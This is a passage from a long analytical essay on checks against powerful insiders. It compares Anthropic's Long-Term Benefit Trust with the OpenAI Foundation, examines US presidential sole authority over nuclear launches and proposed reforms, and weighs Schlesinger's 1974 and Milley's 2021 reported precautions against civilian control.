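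The plan depends heavily on the Trust keeping all four of its seats filled. If one were empty, the vote would be three to three. The critics could still win three to two if a conflict of interest kept Amodei from voting on his own dismissal, but his lawyers would probably contest his exclusion.

Amodei's colleagues might also turn against him. Any four of the other six founders could direct the Class F share without him, and he could lose his place in Founder LLC if he were dismissed for "cause". His position therefore depends on the trust of people who have worked with him for years. This is a limited check, since a close group of founders may be the last to notice that one of them has changed.

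If the other founders stayed loyal, the employees could decide the outcome. They could threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did, and they might also be able to vote to weaken the Trust. The trustees would have to quickly persuade several thousand people who own shares in the company. Anthropic's design gives the overseers a stronger legal position than an ordinary board has against a controlling founder, but it may also give the staff a lawful way to overrule them.

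### The case for Anthropic's design

Anthropic argues that a company building dangerous technology needs protection from short-term investors. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told TIME that more time for testing makes researchers more confident that a launch is safe, but that having the best model on sale brings a clear commercial advantage. He did not want investors to push Anthropic into releasing a model it was unsure about. The founders' votes also make a hostile takeover harder. The Straits Times reports that the prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and cites revenue they have given up, for example by limiting access to a model that was unusually good at hacking and by not building image or video generators.

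These are reasonable arguments for protecting the company from shareholders. They are weaker as evidence that someone can restrain the founders, since the founders' company made these choices voluntarily.

Anthropic has also offered a reassurance that is hard to reconcile with the Trust's purpose. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, worried investors and customers asked Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't. This was plausible then, because the Trust had not yet elected any directors. Today its four directors could dismiss Amodei as suddenly as four directors dismissed Altman. If they couldn't, the Trust would be a much weaker safeguard than the company suggests.

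### How the two compare

| Question | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The Foundation's own board | The trustees, though executives chose the first five |
| Which directors can it remove? | All of them | Four of seven |
| Can it halt a release? | Yes, through the Safety and Security Committee | Only by acting through its directors |
| How does it learn about the company? | Shared directors and two observers | Its directors, and advance notice of major corporate actions |
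| Who can change its powers? | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Has it acted against the leadership? | Its predecessor dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned | No known case |

The law paper that Fortune described favors Anthropic's model, though the paper appeared before the founders received their Class F share. That view is easiest to defend on grounds of independence, because Anthropic's trustees have no stake in the company, while many of the Foundation's directors help run the business they are supposed to supervise.

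OpenAI's arrangement is better in two other respects. The Foundation has more power, because it can replace the whole board and can halt a release without dismissing anyone. Also, if OpenAI's leaders tried to strip the Foundation of its rights, the attorneys general could object, regardless of what employees and investors wanted.

Anthropic has no equivalent. Its status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but Israel told TIME that he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who didn't. He said the status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". If the trustees stopped doing their job, nobody outside the company would have a clear right to make them resume it.

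Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that self-regulation by AI companies would be unenforceable without outside oversight, even if everyone involved meant well. They argued in The Economist in 2024 that governments had to take an active part. The attorneys general's conditions partly meet that demand at OpenAI, but they cover only one company and depend on officials being willing to enforce them.

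## Who can stop a US president from ordering a nuclear strike?

Governments might help to oversee AI companies, but the US government has its own apex insider, since nobody can legally veto a president's order to use nuclear weapons. Officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order, though few would know enough to recognise one. The launch procedures check that the order comes from the president, but not whether the president is sane.

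### How one person came to hold the power

The president's exclusive power over nuclear weapons, known as sole authority, began as a way to stop the atomic bombing of Japan. Harry Truman had little to do with the order to bomb Hiroshima. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved it, and Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. According to Knight-Boyle, Marshall replied by hand that nobody was to drop it on Japan "without express authority from the President".

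Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had also just offered to surrender, so he had less military reason to continue.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of nuclear weapons from the army to a five-member civilian commission appointed by the president. It let the president decide when to hand weapons to the armed forces, but it did not require his approval for each use. In September 1948, the National Security Council adopted a policy that explicitly left the decision to use them to the president "when he considers such decision to be required". No statute explicitly grants the president sole authority, so it rests mainly on policy and on the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

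In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Truman's defence secretary wanted the military to have custody of the atomic bombs. Truman objected that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The bombs had no locks yet, so anyone who held one could have set it off. Reserving the decision for one elected civilian was a sensible safeguard against rogue officers, but it did not protect against a reckless president.

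The reason for sole authority changed after the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the late 1940s the US bomber force expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours, and missiles later cut the time to minutes. At first, the need for speed gave more people the power to use nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use them against a major attack if they could not reach him in time or at all.

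The advance permissions worried John F. Kennedy's advisers. In 1961, McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, whichever country was responsible. Lyndon Johnson had those orders revised, and later governments gradually withdrew the advance permissions as communications improved. The decision returned to the president alone. Truman had wanted to make the weapons harder to use, but the main argument for leaving the decision to a single person was now that one person could act quickly.

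### From the order to the launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between cases in which the military wakes up the president and cases in which the president wakes up the military. When the military wakes the president, the time limits are severe. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Satellites detect it almost at once and ground radars may confirm it about 10 minutes after launch, which leaves the president less than 10 minutes to decide. When the president wakes the military, nobody is attacking and there is no deadline. The steps are nearly the same in both cases:

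1. The president may consult advisers. A command centre at the Pentagon would normally call a conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces. They can question the reasons for a strike, but the president doesn't have to invite them or take their advice.
2. The president chooses a strike. A military aide carries a briefcase, known as the football, that contains a book of prepared options. Lawyers have already reviewed these options under the law of armed conflict. Planners can put together a small new option fairly quickly, with a faster legal review.
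3. The president proves his identity with a code from a card known as the biscuit. The command centre checks that the caller is the president.
4. The command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, with the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. It can send this about a minute after the president gives the order.
5. The launch crews compare codes in the message with codes in their safes, to check that the order is genuine. Land-based missiles can fire about two minutes after the crews receive it, and submarines need about 15 minutes.

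The first missile could leave its silo about three minutes after the president gave the order. *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (2017) noted that a president can end nuclear operations when necessary, but nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

Only the optional conference in step 1 gives anyone a natural occasion to ask whether the strike is a good idea. The legal review in step 2 took place largely before the crisis, so it can't cover the president's reasons on the day. Every later check confirms identity or authenticity, which a code can do because there is a right answer to compare it with. Sound judgement can't be confirmed that way. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, and Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, made the same point in a book they wrote together. Goldsmith's *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*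 (2026) quotes their conclusion that the system is "not designed to check unreasonable, irrational, or impulsive presidential commands".

Former officials say a president's order would be carried out less automatically than this suggests. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy chief, told senators in 2017 that the president "would not make this decision by himself", because the procedure is meant to bring in senior advisers. He was describing what he expected to happen, but no law requires the president to consult them.

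Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, expects that an unexpected order would be delayed, depending on whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If they weren't, he told Knight-Boyle, the officer taking the call should tell the president that the military needed more information, rather than refuse. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, is more worried about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when officers would already have an obvious reason to be discussing nuclear weapons and an impulsive order would look less strange.

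### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

American military law requires service members to obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. Under the law of armed conflict, a nuclear strike must serve a military purpose (necessity), be aimed at military targets and not civilians (distinction), and not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain (proportionality).

In November 2017 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee examined how much protection this offers, in the first congressional hearing on the subject since 1976. Donald Trump had threatened North Korea with "fire and fury", and Senator Ben Cardin said voters in Maryland kept asking him whether the president could really order a nuclear attack without any controls. The committee's transcript, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), records Kehler's assurance that the military "does not blindly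 follow orders". Cardin asked him whether the head of Strategic Command could refuse a presidential order that failed the legal tests. Kehler said "Yes", but added that this would lead to a "very difficult conversation", according to PBS's *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused*.

Kehler was talking about senior commanders. He wrote in his statement that launch crews must have "complete confidence" that their superiors have already enforced the law. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, a Vietnam veteran training to join a missile crew, asked how he could tell that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. It held that a launch officer did not need to know what checks there were on the president's decision, but Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being.

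The Air Force had a practical point. A crew in an underground bunker receives a short coded message with almost no information about why the president has ordered a strike, so it can't judge whether the strike is proportionate. But this leaves the duty to refuse with a handful of officers at the command centre and Strategic Command, who would be in a weak position too.

Officers who refused a strike order would be acting against a presumption that the president's orders are lawful. An officer who wrongly disobeys a lawful order faces up to five years' confinement in peacetime and possibly death in wartime. The president could also dismiss anyone who objected and look for someone more compliant. For this reason, a contributor to the Los Angeles Times doubts that refusal would stop a determined president (*No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons*, 2026).

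The law also leaves a lot of room for argument. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that he thinks a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if planners could show that it would save 170 million American ones. The officers on the call would have to rely on a forecast made in a hurry, perhaps by people who report to the president. International courts could disagree only after the strike.

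Even a brave and well-informed officer has a duty to refuse only unlawful orders, and a disturbed president could give a lawful one. Suppose a president at war picks the most destructive of three options because he is enraged or confused. If that option is lawful, the officers must carry it out. Kehler's answer to Cardin was about the legality of the order, so it did not address Hering's question, 44 years earlier, about the president's state of mind.

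An officer could disobey, whatever the law required. Goldsmith notes that many people stand between the president and the missiles, and any of them could refuse at the risk of dismissal or a court martial. In 1974 and 2021, subordinates reportedly prepared to slow down a president they feared, but as far as is known, neither president gave a nuclear order for them to refuse.

### The war with Iran

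The American war with Iran in 2026 made these questions urgent again. In January the New York Times had asked Trump whether there were any limits on his global powers. He said there was one: "My own morality. My own mind." On 7 April he wrote online that "a whole civilization" would die that night.

Goldsmith thinks that Trump's mind and morality are the only limits on his use of nuclear weapons in Iran. Most international lawyers, he writes, would consider most if not all nuclear strikes in that war illegal, so in theory officers would have a clear duty to refuse. He doubts they would, because he believes the administration is organised to approve whatever the president wants. He cites the American attacks on boats that the government linked to drug smuggling. Trump had declared that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, and government lawyers approved the attacks without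 questioning this. If they approved a nuclear strike in the same way, an officer who doubted its legality would have to go against the government's lawyers as well as the president.

This prediction is well informed but unproven, and approving attacks on boats is a much smaller step than approving a nuclear strike. Kehler, who knows the officers' side of the system better, told Knight-Boyle that he couldn't imagine officers simply carrying out an illegal order, though he conceded that it was theoretically possible. No case settles the disagreement. In April a retired CIA analyst claimed that a general had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes, but the White House called the story false and nobody has corroborated it, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*.

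Slovic and McDermott (2026) argue in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that could lead to an indefensible use of nuclear weapons. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* that by November more than 200 organisations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

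However, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that "we just can't ever use" nuclear weapons, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. His threats may have been bluffs, but an officer who received a launch order could not check which of his statements reflected his real intentions.

### Requiring a vote in Congress

Kehler's testimony did not reassure Senator Ed Markey, who said at the 2017 hearing that Americans should not trust "the generals to be a check on the President". He and Representative Ted Lieu want Congress to be the check instead. Their bill, the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike.

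They argue that a first nuclear strike is plainly an act of war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. McKeon's testimony partly supports them. He said a war the United States started with Russia, China, North Korea or Iran would need authorisation from Congress, whichever weapons the president used, but he accepted that a president could act alone to stop an imminent attack. Presidents of both parties have often used force without asking Congress.

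In *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, the commentator David Sirota thinks the bill would also help military leaders reject a first-strike order that came without proof of approval. This may be its most useful feature, because an officer's duty to refuse would then depend on whether Congress had voted for the strike, which is public and easy to check. Whether a strike is proportionate can be harder to judge.

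The bill's definition of a first strike could cause trouble, however. It counts any nuclear attack as a first strike unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have first confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies. Missiles still in the air might not count, in which case the president would have to wait for them to land before he could legally respond. The wording also makes retaliation depend on two officials who might be dead or out of reach.

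Knight-Boyle raises a different problem. If the country were already at war, the bill would restrict how the commander-in-chief could fight it, and the courts might find that unconstitutional. The sponsors can reply that Congress has clear authority over spending, but nobody knows whether that would persuade a court.

The idea has never come close to becoming law. Senator William Fulbright tried something similar in 1972. The current bill dates from the Obama administration, so it was not originally a response to Trump. Markey and Lieu reintroduced it in January 2025 with 26 co-sponsors in the House and seven in the Senate, but it had not received a hearing when Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* appeared.

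The Los Angeles Times contributor would accept a weaker rule, under which the president had to consult congressional leaders before a first strike but didn't need their approval. There could be exceptions for a declared war or an imminent nuclear attack. This would be quicker than requiring approval and easier to defend in court. The president would have to hear from people he can't fire, but he could still ignore their advice.

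### Adding a second official

Other proposals would add one or two officials to the launch procedure. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, professors at Columbia University, suggested in 2017 that the defence secretary should certify that an order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. Neither certification would be needed if the country was under attack. A bill introduced by Representative Scott Peters in May 2025 would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was both valid and legal.

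These plans would bring a lawyer or a senior civilian into the process without waiting for hundreds of legislators. They would also give an officer who doubted an order something definite to ask for. Betts and Waxman thought it unwise to rely on military disobedience without clear legal backing, and an officer would have that backing to refuse an order that lacked a certificate.

This kind of certificate would not cover sanity either. The defence secretary would confirm that the order came from the president, which the codes already establish, and the attorney general would confirm that it was lawful, so a reckless but lawful order would still be certified.

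Some reformers would go further and extend the two-person rule to the president by requiring a second official's consent. That official could object to the president's judgement as well as to the legality of the order. Knight-Boyle thinks this would give an unelected official a veto over an elected president, and she doubts that the courts would allow it. The obvious candidate is the defence secretary, whom the president chooses and can dismiss. A president set on a strike could replace a reluctant secretary, although finding a successor would take time and might alert others.

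Requiring a second person's approval would also make the system less reliable in a surprise attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the president and the defence secretary each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being dead or unreachable. The chance that at least one is unavailable is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or nearly 10 per cent, so requiring both would almost double the risk that the country couldn't respond. An exception for enemy attack would avoid most of this added risk, but someone would have to decide whether it applied, possibly within minutes.

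### The case for leaving the system alone

In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, Whitlark (2019) opposes such limits. She accepts that one person has almost complete control over the country's most destructive weapons, but argues that restricting this control would weaken deterrence and so might make nuclear war more likely.

Whitlark relies on what Feaver and other scholars call the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never go off by accident or without authorisation. Measures that help with one aim can hurt the other. An enemy might take more risks if it believed that Congress might delay or block a launch. A debate among 535 legislators could also leak. Allies that rely on American nuclear protection might lose confidence in it and build nuclear weapons of their own.

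The dilemma leaves out the danger Hering had in mind. A launch ordered by a deranged president would count as authorised, so a system could satisfy both halves of the rule and still carry it out.

Whitlark's argument is strong for retaliation. If missiles are on their way, Congress has no time to debate, and Markey and Lieu don't propose that it should. Her argument is weaker for a first strike that the president has days to consider. Cardin pointed out in 2017 that a nuclear conflict was more likely to grow out of a crisis with a country such as North Korea than to begin with a massive surprise attack, and that in such a crisis the president might have time to consult Congress.

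The hardest disagreement is about threats to strike first. The United States reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, partly to discourage attacks on its allies. If those threats prevent wars, requiring a vote in Congress raises the risk of war, because an enemy might expect the vote to fail. If hardly anyone believes the threats, or if American conventional forces are enough to deter attacks, the added risk is small. Joe Biden took roughly the second view as vice president, saying in January 2017 that it was hard to imagine a plausible situation in which the United States would need to use nuclear weapons first.

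The Arms Control Association's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* reported that all three witnesses at the 2017 hearing urged caution about changing the procedures. Kehler warned that conflicting signals could confuse or even paralyse the nuclear forces at a critical moment. He had spent much of his career in those forces and might be expected to trust them, but Feaver, an academic, was wary too. Feaver said that subordinates tend to invent ways around controls they find cumbersome, and that their superiors may not know about these workarounds.

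Whitlark suggests educating presidents about nuclear weapons, rehearsing difficult decisions with them, and having defence and legal officials discuss possible strikes with Congress in peacetime. She also regards the 25th Amendment as the right remedy for an unfit president. These measures would help a president who wanted to decide well, but they would do little to stop one who didn't, unless others removed him before he gave the order.

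Feaver prefers reforms that give the president and his advisers more time. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina, an arms-control specialist, would take land-based missiles off high alert so that a president could not launch them within minutes of a false alarm. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart properly after being switched off, and that two rivals in a crisis might race to put their missiles back on alert. Even if engineers fixed the restart problem, a president who wanted to strike could still use the submarines, which would remain ready.

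Knight-Boyle reviewed these options in 2025 and concluded that sole authority might be the best available way to control nuclear weapons. She meant this as a criticism of keeping the weapons at all, and she argues that only abolishing them would remove the risk. Her pessimism seems justified for retaliation but less so for unprovoked first strikes, where requiring approval would not slow the response to an attack. Dumbacher also thinks restraints on a first strike are possible, although she doesn't expect the current bills to pass. A president could introduce a similar rule without Congress, but a successor could cancel it, and Knight-Boyle doubts any president would do so voluntarily.

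### The president and the laboratory chief

The head of an AI laboratory resembles the president in that both give orders to people whose job is to check that an instruction is authorised and then carry it out, and both can dismiss those who refuse. But voters choose the president and can replace him after four years, while the public has no vote on who runs a laboratory. A president can't change the Constitution and statutes that limit him on his own, whereas a chief executive may be able to rewrite the company policy that is supposed to restrain him. Congress could write a rule requiring approval for a nuclear launch because a launch is a single act that everyone would recognise. A laboratory chief could do harm through a long series of ordinary-looking decisions about training, access and security, and it would be harder to say which of them needed a second signature. The best argument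 for letting a president act alone is that he may have only minutes to respond to an attack, but a chief executive deciding whether to release a model or remove its safeguards can nearly always wait for someone else to agree.

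## What did subordinates do about a feared president in 1974 and 2021?

In the summer of 1974 and in January 2021, senior Pentagon officials reportedly asked military commanders to check with them before acting on orders from the president. James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's defense secretary, very probably made such a request, but it may have been about troops and not nuclear weapons. General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under Donald Trump, says he only went over the usual procedures with his staff. Neither president gave an order that tested these arrangements, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

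### The stories about Schlesinger

By spring 1974, Watergate was threatening to end Nixon's presidency. He had reportedly alarmed his advisers by saying he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later "70 million people will be dead". TIME recounts that Joseph Laitin, a government spokesman, took two worries to Defense Secretary James Schlesinger. One was that Nixon might order a nuclear strike without Schlesinger knowing. The other was that Nixon might refuse to leave office and call in troops to protect himself. Later accounts often conflate the two.

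The first press reports appeared about two weeks after Nixon resigned on 9 August. Pearls and Irritations quotes the Washington Post of 22 August, which reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had "kept a close watch" for orders to military units that bypassed the normal chain of command. Three days later, a senior Pentagon official told the New York Times that Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact units directly to block the "constitutional process". The official called this concern hypothetical.

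Schlesinger turned out to be the source of the story. He had told reporters about his precautions at a press luncheon, according to OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history. Accounts published since then disagree about what he asked for:

- In 1983 the reporter Seymour Hersh wrote that Schlesinger had asked General George Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, for a commitment. If the White House ordered the use of military force, the chiefs were not to respond without immediately informing Schlesinger.
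- In a 1991 interview, Schlesinger said that any White House order that had not come through him was to go to him and "not to be acted upon".
- Admiral James Holloway, who was then head of the Navy, remembered a request that nobody carry out any order unless all the chiefs agreed to it.
- The journalist Garrett Graff wrote in 2022 that commanders were to check any nuclear launch order with either Schlesinger or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state.

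These requests would have had different effects. Informing Schlesinger would not by itself have stopped an order. Sending him the orders that bypassed him would not have affected orders sent through regular channels. Holloway's version would have given each of the chiefs a veto over the president, and Graff's would have given a role to a diplomat with no place in the military chain of command.

According to UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983), Hersh also wrote that Schlesinger prepared for a confrontation in Washington by finding out how fast the Army's 82nd Airborne Division could get there from North Carolina. Schlesinger distrusted the Marine commandant, General Robert Cushman, who had earlier ordered CIA support for illegal operations involving a White House team.

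### How strong is the 1974 evidence?

Stanley Kutler, a historian of Watergate, thought the story was false. In History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, he argued that it came from Schlesinger alone and that no documents or other officials supported it. Kutler described three messages sent to commanders around the time of the resignation. Brown's, on 8 August, advised increased vigilance. Two more followed the next day under Schlesinger's name, one passing on the new president's thanks and the other promising him the department's loyalty. Kutler found nothing in those two about stopping a coup.

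He was right about the documents, but his claim about the officials was too broad. One of the Joint Chiefs told Hersh that Brown had relayed Schlesinger's request, and recalled sitting with the other chiefs "looking at our fingernails". In a popular history article, Taylor quotes Holloway saying that they "almost fell off" their chairs, and quotes Brown defending Schlesinger for raising the matter. The article adds only limited support, because Holloway could have been Hersh's unnamed chief and Taylor doesn't say where many of the quotations come from. But the chiefs had no obvious reason to invent a request that embarrassed them.

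The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* defends Schlesinger, claiming that most historians believe the story and suggesting that nobody would have written down such orders. That is a sensible explanation for the lack of documents, but it isn't evidence that the orders existed.

It also fits badly with Graff's version, which depends on a written message. Graff found an officer who had served in a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria in August 1974 and remembered seeing an order from Schlesinger. The officer asked for anonymity and was paraphrasing from memory nearly half a century later. According to Axios' *First look* (2022), he recalled an order that "no troops shall be deployed" unless Kissinger co-signed. This wording does not mention a nuclear launch, although a unit with nuclear weapons might have taken it to cover one.

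Kissinger was also an odd choice because he and Schlesinger were feuding. In early June, Schlesinger had told his subordinates to accept no guidance "under the sun" from the State Department. Schlesinger might have set the feud aside in an emergency, but one anonymous recollection is not enough evidence for the version that includes Kissinger.

The official history doesn't settle the question. Its first chapter reports what the newspapers, Ford and Schlesinger said. A later chapter, the OSD Historical Office's *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, treats Schlesinger's "scheme" as fact and says he meant to vet Nixon's orders and perhaps cancel them. The first chapter's sources are Ford's memoir, an interview with Schlesinger and an earlier study by the same office, so the history adds little independent support for the claim.

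The evidence therefore best supports the claim that Schlesinger asked Brown to make sure that White House orders reached him. There is much weaker evidence that he required a second signature on Nixon's nuclear orders.

### What Milley did in January 2021

Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That September, the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa described in their book *Peril* how Milley had responded two days after the attack. Milley gave his own account to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 September. His opening statement appears in Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021).

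| Event | Woodward and Costa's account | Milley's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting at the Pentagon, 8 January | He told senior officers to consult him first if they received an order to attack, and asked each to agree aloud | He held a short meeting with key members of his staff to refresh their knowledge of the procedures |
| Call with Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, 8 January | He agreed with her that Trump was in mental decline | He told her he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health |
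| Calls to General Li Zuocheng of China, 30 October and 8 January | The calls were secret, and he promised to warn China if he were ordered to attack | He coordinated the calls with the defense secretary's staff and told Li that the United States would not attack |

The two accounts of the Pentagon meeting differ over who attended and what they agreed to. The Japan Times (2021) reports that Milley told the officers to "do the process" with him and considered their spoken agreement "an oath". Milley mentions no promise in his opening statement. A refresher on familiar procedures would not normally require a promise, so if the officers did make one, he probably wanted more from them than he told the senators.

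The two descriptions could still overlap. Milley said that presidential and Pentagon directives make the chairman part of the process, so that the president is fully informed before using nuclear weapons. Asking officers to include him might then have meant asking them to follow the rules. But under the launch procedure the president can leave the advisers out. If Trump had done so and given a valid order to an officer who had promised to consult Milley, the promise would have had no effect unless the officer waited, and waiting would have given Milley a power to delay the president that no rule gave him. Neither account makes clear whether Milley expected the officer to wait.

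Pelosi also wanted Trump declared unable to serve. She had asked for an immediate call about unspecified "urgent matters", according to a memo by Milley described in CNN's *Memos from Milley Show Timeline of Communications Between Trump's Defense Department* (2021). When she asked about Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons, Milley repeatedly assured her that there was no chance of an "illegal, unauthorized or accidental launch". That assurance didn't cover what she seems to have feared most, a reckless but lawful order from the president. He also told her that the president "doesn't launch them alone", which is true only in that other people have to carry out the order.

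According to Salina Post (2021), Milley's remark about his qualifications appeared to discount the book's claim that he had agreed with Pelosi about Trump's decline. But he could have both agreed with Pelosi and made the remark, since people often sympathise with a worried caller and then decline to give a diagnosis. The remark doesn't show what he privately believed.

Milley's case is strongest on the calls to China. He testified that intelligence showed the Chinese feared an American attack. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, directed him to make the October call, and eight people sat in on it. Eleven attended the January call, and Milley told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and the White House chief of staff, Mark Meadows, about it soon after. He offered the senators phone logs, emails and witnesses. The Chinese had asked for the January call on 31 December, so Milley didn't arrange it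 in response to the attack on the Capitol.

These details make it hard to believe that the calls were secret within the government. They don't settle whether Milley promised to warn Li of an attack, an allegation that DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) also reports from the book. In his opening statement, Milley said his message was "We are not going to attack you" and did not address a warning. Such a promise might have calmed Li, but keeping it would have meant telling an adversary about an attack the president had ordered.

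Milley also said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China. By his account, he used the calls to explain the president's intentions, not to restrain him. The Pentagon meeting is a better comparison with 1974. Woodward and Costa write that Milley knew he was "pulling a Schlesinger". If so, he was following a precedent that historians still dispute.

### The secretary commands and the chairman advises

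Schlesinger and Milley had different legal powers. Orders to American troops run from the president through the defense secretary, who can properly object if the White House contacts a unit directly. In the modest version of his request, Schlesinger only asked commanders to respect that route. The request gave him no right to block a lawful order that Nixon sent through him.

Accounts differ on whether the defense secretary is in the chain of command for nuclear orders. Literary Hub's *How We Learned to Start Fearing the Bomb, Again* says that neither the secretary nor the Joint Chiefs have ever been in it. Goldsmith's *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons* quotes a passage that lists the secretary first among the people in the chain who could refuse. Either way, if Schlesinger did require his own or Kissinger's approval for a launch, he was creating a new veto and could not claim to be protecting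 the existing rules.

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs is the president's main military adviser and commands no forces. "By law, I am not in the chain of command and I know that," Milley told the senators. He said he was in the "chain of communication", which entitled him to give advice and pass on information. He could remind officers to keep him informed, but he had no authority to make them wait for his approval. Ordering them to wait would have been a bigger step for Milley than for Schlesinger.

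### Would either have changed anything?

No order came, so neither arrangement is known to have prevented anything. Kutler said that, apart from Schlesinger's remarks, no evidence had emerged that Nixon or his staff even considered military resistance.

Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that on 2 August 1974 Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, told him it might be necessary to put the 82nd Airborne around the White House to protect the president. Kissinger called this nonsense, and Haig said he agreed and only wanted him to know what ideas people were discussing. If the memoir is accurate, two senior aides rejected the idea independently of Schlesinger's precautions.

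Ordinary procedure might also have caught an irregular order to move troops. Brown said that such an order had to pass through a Pentagon command centre, and that he would have known about it in two minutes and been in Schlesinger's office 30 seconds later. That would have left time to intervene before an airborne division could reach Washington.

A nuclear order moves faster. Under the procedure Knight-Boyle describes, the command centre can send the launch message about a minute after the president gives the order. If Brown's timings applied to a nuclear order, the news would have reached Schlesinger too late. His instruction could have made a difference only if it told officers to hold the order until he replied, and that version has the weakest evidence.

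Even a clear instruction would have depended on Schlesinger keeping his job. Taylor believes, though he admits this is speculation, that Nixon could have dismissed him and brought troops to Washington, and that the chiefs would have acquiesced. Holloway thought the chiefs would have "found a way to make sure that the right thing happened" without any special arrangement. That would have made Schlesinger's request unnecessary, but if Holloway was wrong, chiefs who disliked the request might not have honoured it in a crisis.

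Subordinates may also have kept the football, the briefcase of strike options, away from Nixon on his last day. Graff wrote, in an account quoted by Coffee or Die, that it stayed at the White House with Gerald Ford when Nixon flew home to California, and that Nixon never noticed. Without it, Nixon would have found it harder to order a launch, but by then he was hours or minutes from losing his authority anyway.

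The effect of the 2021 meeting is also hard to assess, but at most it made a pause before any launch more likely. There is no public evidence that Trump was planning a nuclear strike that January. Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, expects officers to question any launch order that arrives without warning, so they might have called Milley even if he hadn't asked them to.

Neither arrangement could have deterred the president, because a leader can't respond to a check he doesn't know about. But an official who told him would have risked being dismissed. OpenAI's directors faced the same choice when they hid their plans from Sam Altman.

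### A last safeguard or a breach of civilian control?

Both men said they were protecting proper procedure. Schlesinger said he had acted to preserve "the integrity of the chain of command", and in 2000 he said he was proud of having done so. Milley told the senators that he never tried to "usurp authority". Their defenders can add that the request was small compared with the danger. Asking an officer to make one telephone call leaves the president in office and able to repeat the order, whereas a nuclear strike can't be undone.

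This defence works well for an order that breaks the rules, such as a call from a White House aide to a Marine unit. It is much weaker for a valid order from the president. If officers must get someone else's agreement before they obey, that person has a veto, even if he only asks them to "do the process".

The objection is that nobody elected Schlesinger or Milley, and no court or committee approved what they did. Civilian control of the military means that elected leaders decide when to use force, even if the generals disagree with the decision. An official who privately concludes that the president is unfit may be right, but he may also be partisan, ambitious or mistaken, and nobody else can check his judgment if he acts in secret. Milley told Pelosi that he wasn't qualified to assess Trump's mental health, but on Woodward and Costa's account he acted on such an assessment the same day.

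In 1974, Defense Secretary Schlesinger warned the Joint Chiefs about an unstable president. One of the chiefs told Hersh that if they reached any consensus, it was that Schlesinger was "coming unglued".

Ford was even angrier. He wrote that suggesting commanders might take part in "illegal action" during a national crisis was a stab in the back for the armed forces, and called Schlesinger's conduct "inexcusable". General Bruce Palmer, who then led the US Readiness Command, told Kutler that even Schlesinger's bland message of 9 August was insulting. These men had professional pride at stake, but they had a reasonable point that officers who already obey the law may resent a politician who treats them as potential plotters.

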